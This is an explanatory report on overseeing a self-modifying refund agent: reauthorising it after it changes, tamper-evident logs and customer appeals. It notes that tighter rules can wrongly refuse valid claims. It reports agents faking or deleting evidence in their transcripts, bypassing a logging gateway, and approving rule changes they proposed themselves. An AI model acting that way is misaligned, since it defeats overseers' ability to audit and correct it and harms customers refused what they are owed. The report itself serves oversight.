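### A committee that rewrote its own voting rule

The shop may eventually use several AI models to judge changes, and it would then need to know whether they can also change how they reach decisions. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tried this on a small scale. Six AI modules, three using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three using GPT-4, judged six proposals for how a group of computers can agree when some of them are faulty. Each module had its own priority, such as simplicity, cost or the quality of the proofs. All six proposals met fixed technical requirements before the voting began.

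| Voting rule | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| Any module can veto | 0 |
| First rule that the modules designed | 2 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |

To revise the rule they had designed, the modules suggested new settings, including how much support a proposal needed. At least four of the six modules had to approve the change, and five did. External checks confirmed that the fixed requirements still applied, and the researchers kept the old version so they could return to it.

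The study shows that a system can revise its own decision rule within set limits, but not that the revision improved the rule. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz ran each rule once and counted only acceptances, so a rule that accepted everything would have scored best. The approval was also less independent than the five votes suggest, because the modules that voted on the change had also proposed it. Soni's rule would have required a person to approve the change, since the new decision rule accepted more than the old one.

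### Why a changed agent needs fresh authorisation

An operator gives an agent permission to act based on evidence about how it behaves. When the agent changes, some of that evidence no longer applies. Tallam therefore recommends that organisations separate permission to act from permission to change, and decide which internal changes an agent may make, how fast, and who reviews them.

Surapani and colleagues list three reasons to revoke an agent's credentials: a changed prompt, a changed model, and evidence that somebody has tampered with its memory. They also warn that an agent can gain power without any change to its code. If the shop approves an agent to read a calendar and later connects it to email or payments, the earlier approval doesn't cover what the agent can now do. The same can happen when an outside company changes how one of the agent's tools works. In each case, they would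 require new approval or narrower permissions.

An agent can change while its name and login stay the same. Shajari points to research in which a model first learns a behaviour with the help of specialised software around it, and further training then builds that behaviour into its weights, so the software can be removed without losing the behaviour. An access system that recognises the agent by its credentials would not detect the change.

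Asking for approval after every new note would bring back approval fatigue. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a broad permission can hide a change in what the agent does, while frequent requests interrupt its work. Shajari proposes recording which evidence each permission depends on and rechecking only what a change affects. A note about a courier's opening hours would not affect the agent's payment limit, but a note about which customers are honest would trigger a new test, because the limit depends on how well the agent recognises fraud.

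The effects of retraining are especially hard to trace. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* suggests testing a retrained model on tasks outside the one it was meant to improve, and checking for leftover effects after the operator reverses an update. Approving a defined range of future changes in advance, as regulators do for some medical devices, can reduce the number of approval requests.

Permission to save something can also be separate from permission to use it. The shop might let its agent save any routine, but use one only after it has been tested. The agent can still learn freely, but a bad routine stays unused until somebody has looked at it.

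A self-modifying agent may produce a successor and keep running alongside it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) warns that giving each successor a fresh copy of the old permission multiplies budgets and votes. The agent and its successors would need one shared budget, as an agent and its helpers do. If large refunds need two approvals from AI reviewers, one reviewer and its slightly altered copy could supply both.

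Restoring an earlier version raises the same issue. If the shop has cut the payment limit since it last used that version, an old copy restored with its old credentials could spend up to the old limit. The restored copy should get the current permissions, which means storing permissions separately from the agent.

### Can a system become too strict?

Soni describes the tighten-only rule as a way to ensure that an unattended system "can only converge toward caution". That is reassuring if caution means notifying someone, but less so at the shop, where a stricter refund rule means more customers are refused refunds.

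Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims a month, of which 950 are valid and 50 are fraudulent, and the agent tightens its rule twice after finding fraudulent claims that it had paid. Schwarz (2025), in *Countermind*, a proposed security design for language models, uses the term "false-block rate" for the share of legitimate requests that a system wrongly blocks. The results might look like this:

| Refund rule | Fraudulent claims paid | Valid claims refused | False-block rate |
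|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 19 | 2% |
| Tightened once | 5 | 95 | 10% |
| Tightened twice | 2 | 285 | 30% |

Both changes count as tightening, because under each new rule the shop pays only claims it would also have paid under the old one. If the average claim is $50, the first change cuts the shop's monthly payments by $4,050. Only $250 of that would have gone to fraudulent claims and the other $3,800 is owed to customers with valid ones, but the whole amount looks like a saving in the accounts.

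The agent is also likely to see far more evidence for tightening than for loosening, because wrong refusals are harder to catch than wrong payments. An agent that learns from recorded mistakes would therefore keep tightening, and each loosening would have to wait for a busy employee.

Soni's full process offers some protection because it doesn't rely on the tighten-only rule alone. In one set of tests, the system adjusted its thresholds and cut the share of problems it missed from 50–67% to zero, without raising any false alarms. A similar test would reject both of the refund agent's changes if it included enough valid claims with known answers. The shop would have to collect these claims deliberately, because it doesn't know whether the claims the agent has already refused were valid.

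Whether a change is a tightening also depends on which actions the shop counts as consequential. In Shajari's definition, one set of permissions is narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. The new refund rule is narrower if only payments count. If refusing a claim also counts, the rule is broader in one respect, because it lets the agent refuse claims that it previously had to pay, and the change would no longer qualify for automatic approval.

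Stricter settings can reduce safety. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering a notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 would raise the share of actions that trigger a notification from 20% to 41%. People who receive twice as many notifications may read each one less carefully. The strictest of the four voting rules that de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz compared rejected six proposals that met the technical requirements.

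*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends measuring legitimate work that a system delays or rejects as well as the unauthorised actions it stops. At the shop, an employee could review 20 randomly chosen refusals in an hour, at 3 minutes each. About 6 would turn out to be valid claims under the original rule, and about 14 after the first tightening. The review would probably reveal the problem within the first month.

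The shop still has a good reason to let the agent tighten a rule quickly, since a new kind of fraud can spread overnight. It could let the change take effect at once and expire after three days unless someone from customer service confirms it. Because going back to the old rule loosens the restrictions, a person would have to approve the expiry in advance, when the shop first gives the agent the power to change the rules.

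## What makes a record of an AI system's actions trustworthy?

When the shop's agent tightens a refund rule overnight, the employee who reviews the change in the morning has only the log as evidence. Somebody may have altered an entry, or the software may never have written the entry that matters. In the 1990s, cryptographers worked out how to expose alterations. Missing entries are much harder to detect, and a log can pass every cryptographic test even if the software never recorded a refund.

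### What an entry has to hold

A line such as "refund issued, order 5512" proves very little. To judge that payment months later, an auditor needs more detail:

| Field | Example | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and its arguments | Refund $400 on order 5512 to a card ending 0921 | Whether the payment matches what somebody approved |
| Agent version | The model, prompt, notes and tools in use on 3 March | Whether a later change to the agent matters |
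| Policy version | Refund rules, version 12 | Whether the rules allowed the refund at the time |
| Authority relied on | The refund manager's delegation and the approval number | Who permitted it |
| Time | 3 March, 10:02:11 | Whether the approval came before the payment |
| Result | Paid, with the bank's reference | Whether any money moved |

*Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed permissions, stores most of this, along with the outcome of each rule the software applied.

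A record of an agent's actions can easily omit who authorised them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public papers, benchmarks and engineering notes about agents. About 60% clearly described the agent's tools, and a similar share described how developers monitored it. But knowing that an agent called a payment service doesn't show who authorised the call or whether anyone checked it first.

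A trustworthy record includes the result of each action as well as the request, because agents request actions that never happen. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. Of the 3,548 file changes the agent requested, 40 never succeeded. A log that recorded only requests would not distinguish those 40 from the changes that were made.

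### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small edit gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes. To show the arithmetic, a toy function can multiply the previous hash by 7, add the refund in dollars, and keep the last three digits.

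| Entry | Refund | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 000 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 040 |
| 2 | $4,000 | 040 | 280 + 4,000 = 4,280 | 280 |
| 3 | $15 | 280 | 1,960 + 15 = 1,975 | 975 |

Suppose somebody tries to hide the $4,000 refund by changing entry 2 to $400. The calculation now gives 680, but the stored hash is 280, so the edit is detectable. If the editor replaces the stored hash with 680, entry 3 still lists 280 as the previous hash. Correcting that changes entry 3's own hash from 975 to 775. The editor has to rewrite every later entry, and anyone who wrote down 975 beforehand will notice.

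The toy function is far too weak for real use. It would miss a change from $4,000 to $5,000, because both give 280. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

Rewriting the later entries isn't hard either. Khan and Kumar K S's software wrote a chain of 42,398 events in 0.45 seconds on a laptop. One defence is to mix a secret key into each calculation, so that an intruder without the key can't produce a hash that passes the check. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs of this kind, by editing, deleting and reordering entries and by forging hashes. The check caught every attempt. But a key doesn't protect against the people who hold it, and at the shop they may have the most reason to hide a mistake.

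### Checking one entry among a million

To check an early entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to work through every entry in between. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, A to H, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Hashes |
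|---|---|
| Root | ABCDEFGH |
| Groups of four | ABCD, EFGH |
| Pairs | AB, CD, EF, GH |
| Single entries | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that entry C is there, the operator supplies the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The auditor hashes C and combines the result with D to get CD, then with AB to get ABCD, and then with EFGH to get a root. If this root matches the one the auditor already holds, entry C is in the log exactly as shown.

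Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log of agents' actions built on this principle and reports measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries. The auditor also doesn't need to see anyone else's entry, so the shop could show a customer the record of their own refund, with its proof, and reveal nothing readable about the other entries.

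A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the auditor saved the root ABCD yesterday, when the log held entries A to D. Today the log has eight entries. The operator supplies the hash EFGH, and the auditor combines it with the saved root. If the result matches today's root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Other log sizes may need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

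### Why an outsider has to hold a hash

Both proofs depend on a root that the auditor already has. If the shop keeps the only copy of that root, it can alter an old entry, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. Zhang's system stops an agent from altering its own history, but Zhang acknowledges that anyone with full control of the computer can stop the program, change the stored data and rebuild the tree.

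The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone outside the shop at regular intervals. Engineers call a hash deposited this way an anchor or a checkpoint, though it is unrelated to the checkpoints that hold an action for approval. The outsider learns nothing about the shop's customers from the hash, but the shop can no longer change earlier entries without producing a mismatch.

AI agents sometimes have a reason to tamper with the records of their actions. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where outside investigators documented that the agents had tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts. A few limited demonstrations of faking a tool call succeeded. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents shouldn't depend entirely on records that the agents can reach.

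The choice of outsider depends on who might later dispute the record. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, think that a chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have already agreed on an auditor could use a timestamping service, which signs each hash together with the time. A public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, suits disputes in which the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. The shop and its customers are in roughly that position, but few customers would know how to check a blockchain, so a consumer organisation that held the hashes might serve them better.

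### What tamper evidence costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that combines all of these techniques. For each action, it stores eight kinds of information:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that the software checked, and their verdicts
- any human approval, including what the approver saw
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and earlier results that the agent drew on
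- the versions of the code
- for work passed between agents, who asked for it and with what authority

Storing the proposed action separately from the command shows any difference between them. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some providers may forbid customers from logging it.

The recorder links the entries in a chain and groups them into batches of 100, each with its own Merkle tree. It then links each batch to the one before and posts the resulting hash to a public blockchain. The operator keeps the entries, encrypted if it wants to disclose them one at a time.

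Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten different places, adding one protection at a time:

| Protection | Edits and deletions caught | Reordering caught | Rival histories caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, trees and outside anchor | 100% | 100% | 100% |

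The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Only the outside anchor detected a rival history, which is a second version of events that somebody has built to be consistent from some point onwards. Nothing inside the log can reveal such a version.

The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one action in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to sign a batch, which it could do in the background. At assumed prices, anchoring 100,000 actions would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. Most tests used simulated workloads, and a replay of five real coding tasks showed a similar pattern of overheads.

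If the shop's agent handles 300 requests a day and takes ten actions on each, it produces about 1.1 million entries a year. These would fill 560 megabytes, and anchoring them in batches of 100 on the cheap network would cost about $25. The shop mainly has to decide how often to anchor. A batch of 100 takes 48 minutes to fill, and until it is anchored an intruder could rewrite it without leaving a trace. Batches of ten would cut that time to about five minutes and raise the cost to $250 a year, still far less than one $4,000 refund.

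Well-organised entries also save investigators time. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for the relevant safety check returned 79 entries, only one of which was the right one. A search of the recorder's fields returned only that entry. This comparison overstates the recorder's advantage, because many companies already have better tools than a text search.

### Entries that nobody wrote

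A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it has an entry for every relevant event. Hashes protect integrity but do almost nothing for completeness, because software can only hash what it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a log can pass a hash-chain check and still be false. They added a hash chain to the log kept by the software of aider, a coding agent, then made that software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a separate log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28 falsehoods.

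The chain's score follows from how chains work and would have been the same in 2,800 runs. The result is still useful, because companies offer signed and chained logs as audit trails, and a buyer could easily take "tamper-proof" to mean "true". The outside log's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers knew exactly what they had falsified.

Logs can also omit actions without any tampering. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, accepts one tool request per turn. When a model sent three at once, the software rejected the reply, asked for a single request, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 logs from one set of runs lacked requests that the model had made, although each log looked complete.

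An agent can bypass a log. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a gateway that checks and records an agent's actions. In tests of two agent systems with their built-in tools still switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. The gateway's log would have been intact but would have had no entry for the action. *Mandato* describes an auditor who can verify a log's completeness and integrity without trusting the operator, but the auditor can verify completeness only for the entries that reached the log.

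Reading a log carefully is a much less reliable way to detect changes than checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 logs and asked three AI models and a group of volunteers to spot the altered ones. The best model flagged 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. The volunteers, judging by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. The models identified what had gone wrong in a task in 74% to 91% of runs, but they greatly overestimated how much of their evidence had independent support.

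The outside log records what the agent's software can't avoid doing. It sits between the software and the model and copies every message, and it also records every program that runs and every file that changes. Another program then compares the two logs. An entry that appears only in the outside log was omitted from the agent's log, and an entry that appears only in the agent's log was fabricated or edited.

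In the most demanding test of accuracy, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, until the researchers added exceptions for text that the software legitimately writes itself. A company that adopts the method will probably need some time to work out such exceptions.

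The position of the outside log also matters. In one experiment, the software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the copied messages also contained the false result. The record of programs that had run still contained the failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 cases.

None of the 16 agent systems that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the system itself. Three kept a log that the software only adds to, and the other 13 did not. A log kept outside the system also requires trust, because its operator could rewrite it. To check for this in one set of runs, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 exchanges, and every one matched the log. Where no such copy exists, an outside log exposes false records made by the software but not tampering by the log's operator.

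### One claim and three records

Companies make general statements about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check such a statement until it specifies a policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict.

Zhao invents a law-firm-style case in which an agent summarises documents and emails them. The checkable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve, in advance, a permission that lists the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records permissions, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through,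 records deliveries.

The auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records show that at least one email broke the policy. If the breach is a missing permission, the server's log must be complete for the period in question.
- **Supported:** the records show every email that the agent sent, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records don't settle the matter, and the auditor reports what was missing.

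Zhao then varies the evidence:

| Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step, but there are no records of emails | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent did |
| For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the approval came four seconds before delivery | That email complied, but the claim needs the same for every other email |
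| For a second email, the user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission | The claim is contradicted |
| For a third email, the agent's log lists no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for that email |
| The agent's signed and chained log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the extra email, because a person may have used the account |

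The click in the chat window may be a sincere approval, but the agent's own interface recorded it, whereas P-7 requires a permission that the server can confirm. Even a valid permission would not show what the person understood when they gave it, which matters because people approve many dangerous commands.

A single unapproved email contradicts the claim that an agent sent only approved emails, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every email it sent. Zhao proves that the agent's log alone can't provide this evidence. Suppose the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. In another possible history, it also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both. That verdict can't be "supported", which would be wrong in the second history, or "contradicted", which would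 be wrong in the first. Signing the log or giving its hashes to an outsider doesn't help, because the unlogged email affects neither the signature nor the hashes.

The proof assumes that the independent systems are accurate and that the agent's team can't alter them. In the example, however, all three belong to the same firm. They protect well against a faulty agent or a careless team, but less well if the firm's management wants to hide something. Zhao also assumes that the agent's team may omit actions but never invents them, and has not tested the method on real records.

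The shop's bank statement is an excellent independent record of its payments. If the shop claims that two people approved every refund above $500, an auditor can list the payments above $500 from the statement and look for two approvals of each. An auditor who started from the agent's log would miss any payment the agent failed to record.

The bank has no record of refused claims, so if the agent's software doesn't record a refusal either, the only evidence might be an email in the customer's inbox. The shop's website could create a second record by numbering each claim before it reaches the agent and sending the number to the customer. Every number should then match a payment, a refusal or a claim still in progress. A number with no match would show that a record is missing, but not whether the agent handled the claim fairly.

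### Erasing a customer's data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data. This conflicts with the use of hash chains, which are designed so that deleting an entry breaks every link after it. The conflict also arises in practice. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that in 2022 Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation whose logs held too much information about people's erasure requests.

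The usual answer is to keep personal details out of the chain. The software encrypts each entry's content and stores it separately, and the chain contains only a hash of the content and a few basic facts. When a customer asks for erasure, the shop destroys the key. Nobody can then read the content, but its hash remains, so the chain can still be verified. Kodathala's gateway achieves much the same by clearing the encrypted content itself and adding an entry recording that it did so.

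Destroying the right key can be awkward. Agent Flight Recorder generates each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting only the entry's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can generate it again. Deleting the batch key would make up to 99 other entries unreadable unless the shop first re-encrypted them. Anyone with the master secret could also recreate the batch key, since all batch keys are generated from that secret. A shop that expects many requests would do better to give each customer a separate random key and make sure that no backup keeps a copy.

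The data left in the log may still identify somebody. If the chain contains a plain hash of "refund $40 to Ann Smith", anyone who suspects such a refund can hash that sentence and compare the two hashes. Adding a long random number to the content before hashing it, and destroying the number along with the key, prevents this. The time of the refund and the type of action also stay in the log, and could identify the customer if another file lists who contacted the shop that minute.

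It is legally unsettled whether destroying the keys to encrypted data counts as erasing it. *Ghost Vectors* (2026), a study of databases that hide deleted data without removing it, argues that destroying the keys and issuing signed proof of this is stronger evidence of erasure than merely ceasing to return the data. It also notes that NIST lists key destruction among its methods for clearing medical data. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their version counts as legal erasure, because that depends on the country, which details remain and how long the company keeps them.

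The problem is most severe with blockchains, where nobody can delete anything. In 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. It adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, regrets that the guidelines don't say more about when encryption or hashing makes data effectively anonymous. A recorder that posts one hash for 100 entries is in a much better position than one that posts a hash for each customer, but it doesn't yet have a clear rule to rely on.

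Recording less avoids much of this. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Their own log, which stored no message or file content, contained none of these strings. But a log can also hold too little. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it didn't recognise, to protect their privacy, which made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. If the shop erases the content of a refusal too early, it can later prove that it refused somebody on 3 March but not why. The shop would want to keep the reasons at least until the time for an appeal has passed, and laws that require companies to keep logs may set a longer minimum.

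### Logs that watch the staff

A log of an agent's actions also records the actions of the people who work with it, including who approved each refund, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the agent. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 47% said their organisation used its records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One respondent described an "Orwellian feeling" among staff.

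Most respondents who saw changes in their organisation considered them positive. For instance, some employees had become more careful about recording customers' orders. The respondents were not specifically describing AI agents, and the percentages are rough because the survey recruited people through an online platform and relied on their impressions of colleagues.

Resistance can make the record unreliable as well as hurt morale. One respondent had seen people change large amounts of information to meet their targets and then change it back after the audit. A hash chain would preserve both changes, but it can't make the figures true. If the shop's manager used the log to rank employees by refunds approved per hour, employees would have a reason to stop reading the requests. If the manager rewarded slow approvals instead, employees could leave each request open for a minute while doing something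 else.

The shop has to keep people in the log because it needs to know whether its approvers catch bad refunds. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records for monitoring workers. For example, the shop could test its approvers with planted bad refunds and report the catch rate for the whole team. An auditor investigating a particular refund could look up an individual's decisions, and the log would record each lookup.

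## How can people challenge what an autonomous system has done?

The shop's log may contain everything needed to show that a refusal was wrong, but the customer can't see it. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out, the person who authorises an agent is often not the person who needs its mistake corrected, and usually only the first has access to the records.

Suppose a customer named Ruth orders a $120 coat that never arrives. The courier's record shows a delivery to her address, so the refund agent refuses her claim. In fact the driver left the coat at number 41, and Ruth lives at number 14.

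### Two views of contestability

The design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues take a broad view of contestability, in which people should be able to question and change a system while developers are designing it, while it is running, and after it has made a decision. On this view, Ruth's appeal is only part of what the shop needs. Customers or their representatives should also have had a chance to question the plan to trust the courier's record.

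Huang and Grote (2026) take a much narrower view in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They consider a decision contestable if the person affected gets enough information to support a demand to revoke it.

The narrow view is easier to test, because an auditor can read the message Ruth received and judge whether she could build a case from it. But it covers only individual past decisions, and Ruth has to find the error herself. The broad view also covers the rules, but a company could consult people before launch and still leave Ruth with nobody to write to. The shop would need to pass the narrow test before its agent refuses anyone, and meet something closer to the broad view before the agent revises the rules.

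An explanation helps Ruth understand the refusal but doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider it. Recourse means changing her own situation to get a better result next time.

| What Ruth receives | Example | What it does for her |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "Our records show that the parcel arrived" | She knows why the shop refused |
| Recourse | "Choose delivery with a signature next time" | She may avoid the problem on a later order |
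| Successful challenge | The shop accepts that the record is wrong | She gets her $120 back |

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which assumes that the decision was correct, from a challenge, which starts from the possibility that it was wrong. Even good advice about signatures would therefore leave Ruth paying for the courier's mistake.

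### What evidence should reverse a decision?

Suppose the refund agent estimates the probability that a claim is valid and pays if the estimate is above a threshold, τ. In the notation that Freiesleben and colleagues use, it pays if:

p̂(x̃) > τ

x̃ stands for the facts on record and p̂ for the agent's estimate based on them. If the threshold τ is 0.7 and the agent estimates 0.3 for a parcel with a recorded delivery, it refuses the claim. Freiesleben and colleagues compare the result with two standards. A decision is epistemically correct if it matches what the same threshold would give with the true facts and the true probability. It is normatively correct if it matches the truth itself, which here means paying every valid claim and no others.

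If the true probability for an undelivered parcel is 0.95, Ruth's refusal fails both tests. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision like this:

- **Incorrect facts.** The record shows a delivery to Ruth's address, and correcting it would change the result.
- **Overruling evidence that the system ignored.** The courier might have written to Ruth admitting that it lost the coat.
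- **Conflicting predictions.** Two equally well-supported models might put the probability at 0.6 and 0.8, in which case the refusal depended on which one the shop happened to use.

Ruth can supply the first two herself once she knows what the shop relied on. Only the shop can run a second model.

The explanations AI researchers usually recommend are less helpful. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, for instance that the agent would have paid if the coat had cost less than $50. This could be true without giving Ruth any hint that the delivery record was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even an explanation that conflicts with common sense shows only that the model makes errors somewhere among similar cases, which isn't enough to overturn the decision in Ruth's case.

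Huang and Grote also find that counterfactuals are poor at exposing errors in data. They suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. Ruth could ask what would have happened without the delivery record, learn that the agent would have paid, and know which fact to dispute.

### One refusal, from notice to correction

Ruth first needs a **notice** telling her that an agent refused her claim, why it did so, and how to object. "Your claim is closed" would tell her none of this. Notice also has to reach people who are affected but never dealt with the agent. In travel booking, for example, which is one of the cases in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, one person's request can change another traveller's ticket.

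The message should include an **action identifier**, a number that employees can use to find the exact entry in the log. The shop could use the number its website gives each claim before the claim reaches the agent. Without an identifier, Ruth's complaint could sit in a general inbox while employees try to work out which decision she means.

The shop then sends Ruth the **evidence**: the delivery record, the courier's photo and the refund rule the agent applied. The photo shows door number 41, and Ruth replies with a picture of her own door. She doesn't need the agent's full log, which could expose other people's data, but a short proof could show her that nobody has altered her entry. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends keeping such material long enough for people to discover a problem, and preserving the relevant parts once a dispute begins. If the courier deletes photos after 30 days,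 the shop has to save this one as soon as Ruth objects.

The **reviewer** must be impartial and have the power to reverse the refusal. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that reviewers need access to the system's workings. A reviewer who saw only the agent's summary would read "delivered" and probably agree with it. Ruth's photo gives a human reviewer evidence that neither the agent nor an ordinary approver had. This is a reason to expect reviewers to do better than the testers who approved most of Claude Code's dangerous commands, though nobody has measured whether they do for agents like the shop's.

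Both sides should have a **deadline**. Abiri calls for published timelines. The shop might give Ruth 60 days to object and itself 10 days to answer. If it missed its deadline on a small claim, it could pay automatically, so it would gain nothing from being slow.

The **remedy** includes paying Ruth the $120, but the agent may also have saved a note that she makes false claims. If the shop pays her and keeps the note, the agent will be more likely to reject her next claim. The reviewer therefore needs to find and remove whatever the agent learned from the mistake.

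Finally, the shop needs to **correct the system**. It could have the agent compare the door number in each photo with the address, and search the log for other customers the agent refused because of the same driver's records. Abiri wants remedies to repair rules as well as outcomes. Otherwise the shop could keep refusing customers who don't complain, even if it pays everyone who does.

### What developers publish about these controls

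*When Agents Act Unwatched* audited 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers. The audit also covered ways to stop, correct and challenge an agent. In the results, "tool mediation" means a description of the tools and systems through which an agent acts.

| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
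| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent checking | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Contestability counted as clearly visible only if a document described a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review or a remedy. A feedback form alone wasn't enough. Only the general design framework by Alfrink and colleagues met this standard, and it doesn't describe a particular agent. Yet 30 of the 63 documents clearly recognised that agents affect people other than their users.

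The audit covers only what developers and researchers make public, so it can't show how many deployed agents lack an appeals process. A company may describe its process in its terms of service, or not describe it at all, and researchers writing about an agent's programming skill have little reason to discuss complaints. One person did the main coding, with no second coder to check it, and chose documents that describe in unusual detail how agents run. Still, the documentation gap between 40 and 1 is too large for a few doubtful judgements to explain. A buyer comparing agents from these documents would learn a lot about what they can do but very little about what happens to someone like Ruth.

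### Rights in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or the law authorises them. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view, and to contest the decision. The company normally has a month to respond.

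Ruth might not qualify. A refused loan clearly affects someone's life, but a refused $120 refund may not be significant enough. She also wouldn't qualify if an employee had decided her case, because the decision would not have been solely automated, although a token human approval doesn't count under European regulators' guidance. Ruth could still rely on ordinary consumer law, since in the EU a seller usually bears the risk until the buyer has the goods. She could get her money back that way without getting the agent's records.

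Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make Article 22 harder to avoid. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman might have had no effective way to challenge the score, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to shops, if the shops' agents rely heavily on the scores and the effects on customers are serious enough.

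The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation has to be intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might comply by showing how different personal data would have changed the result.

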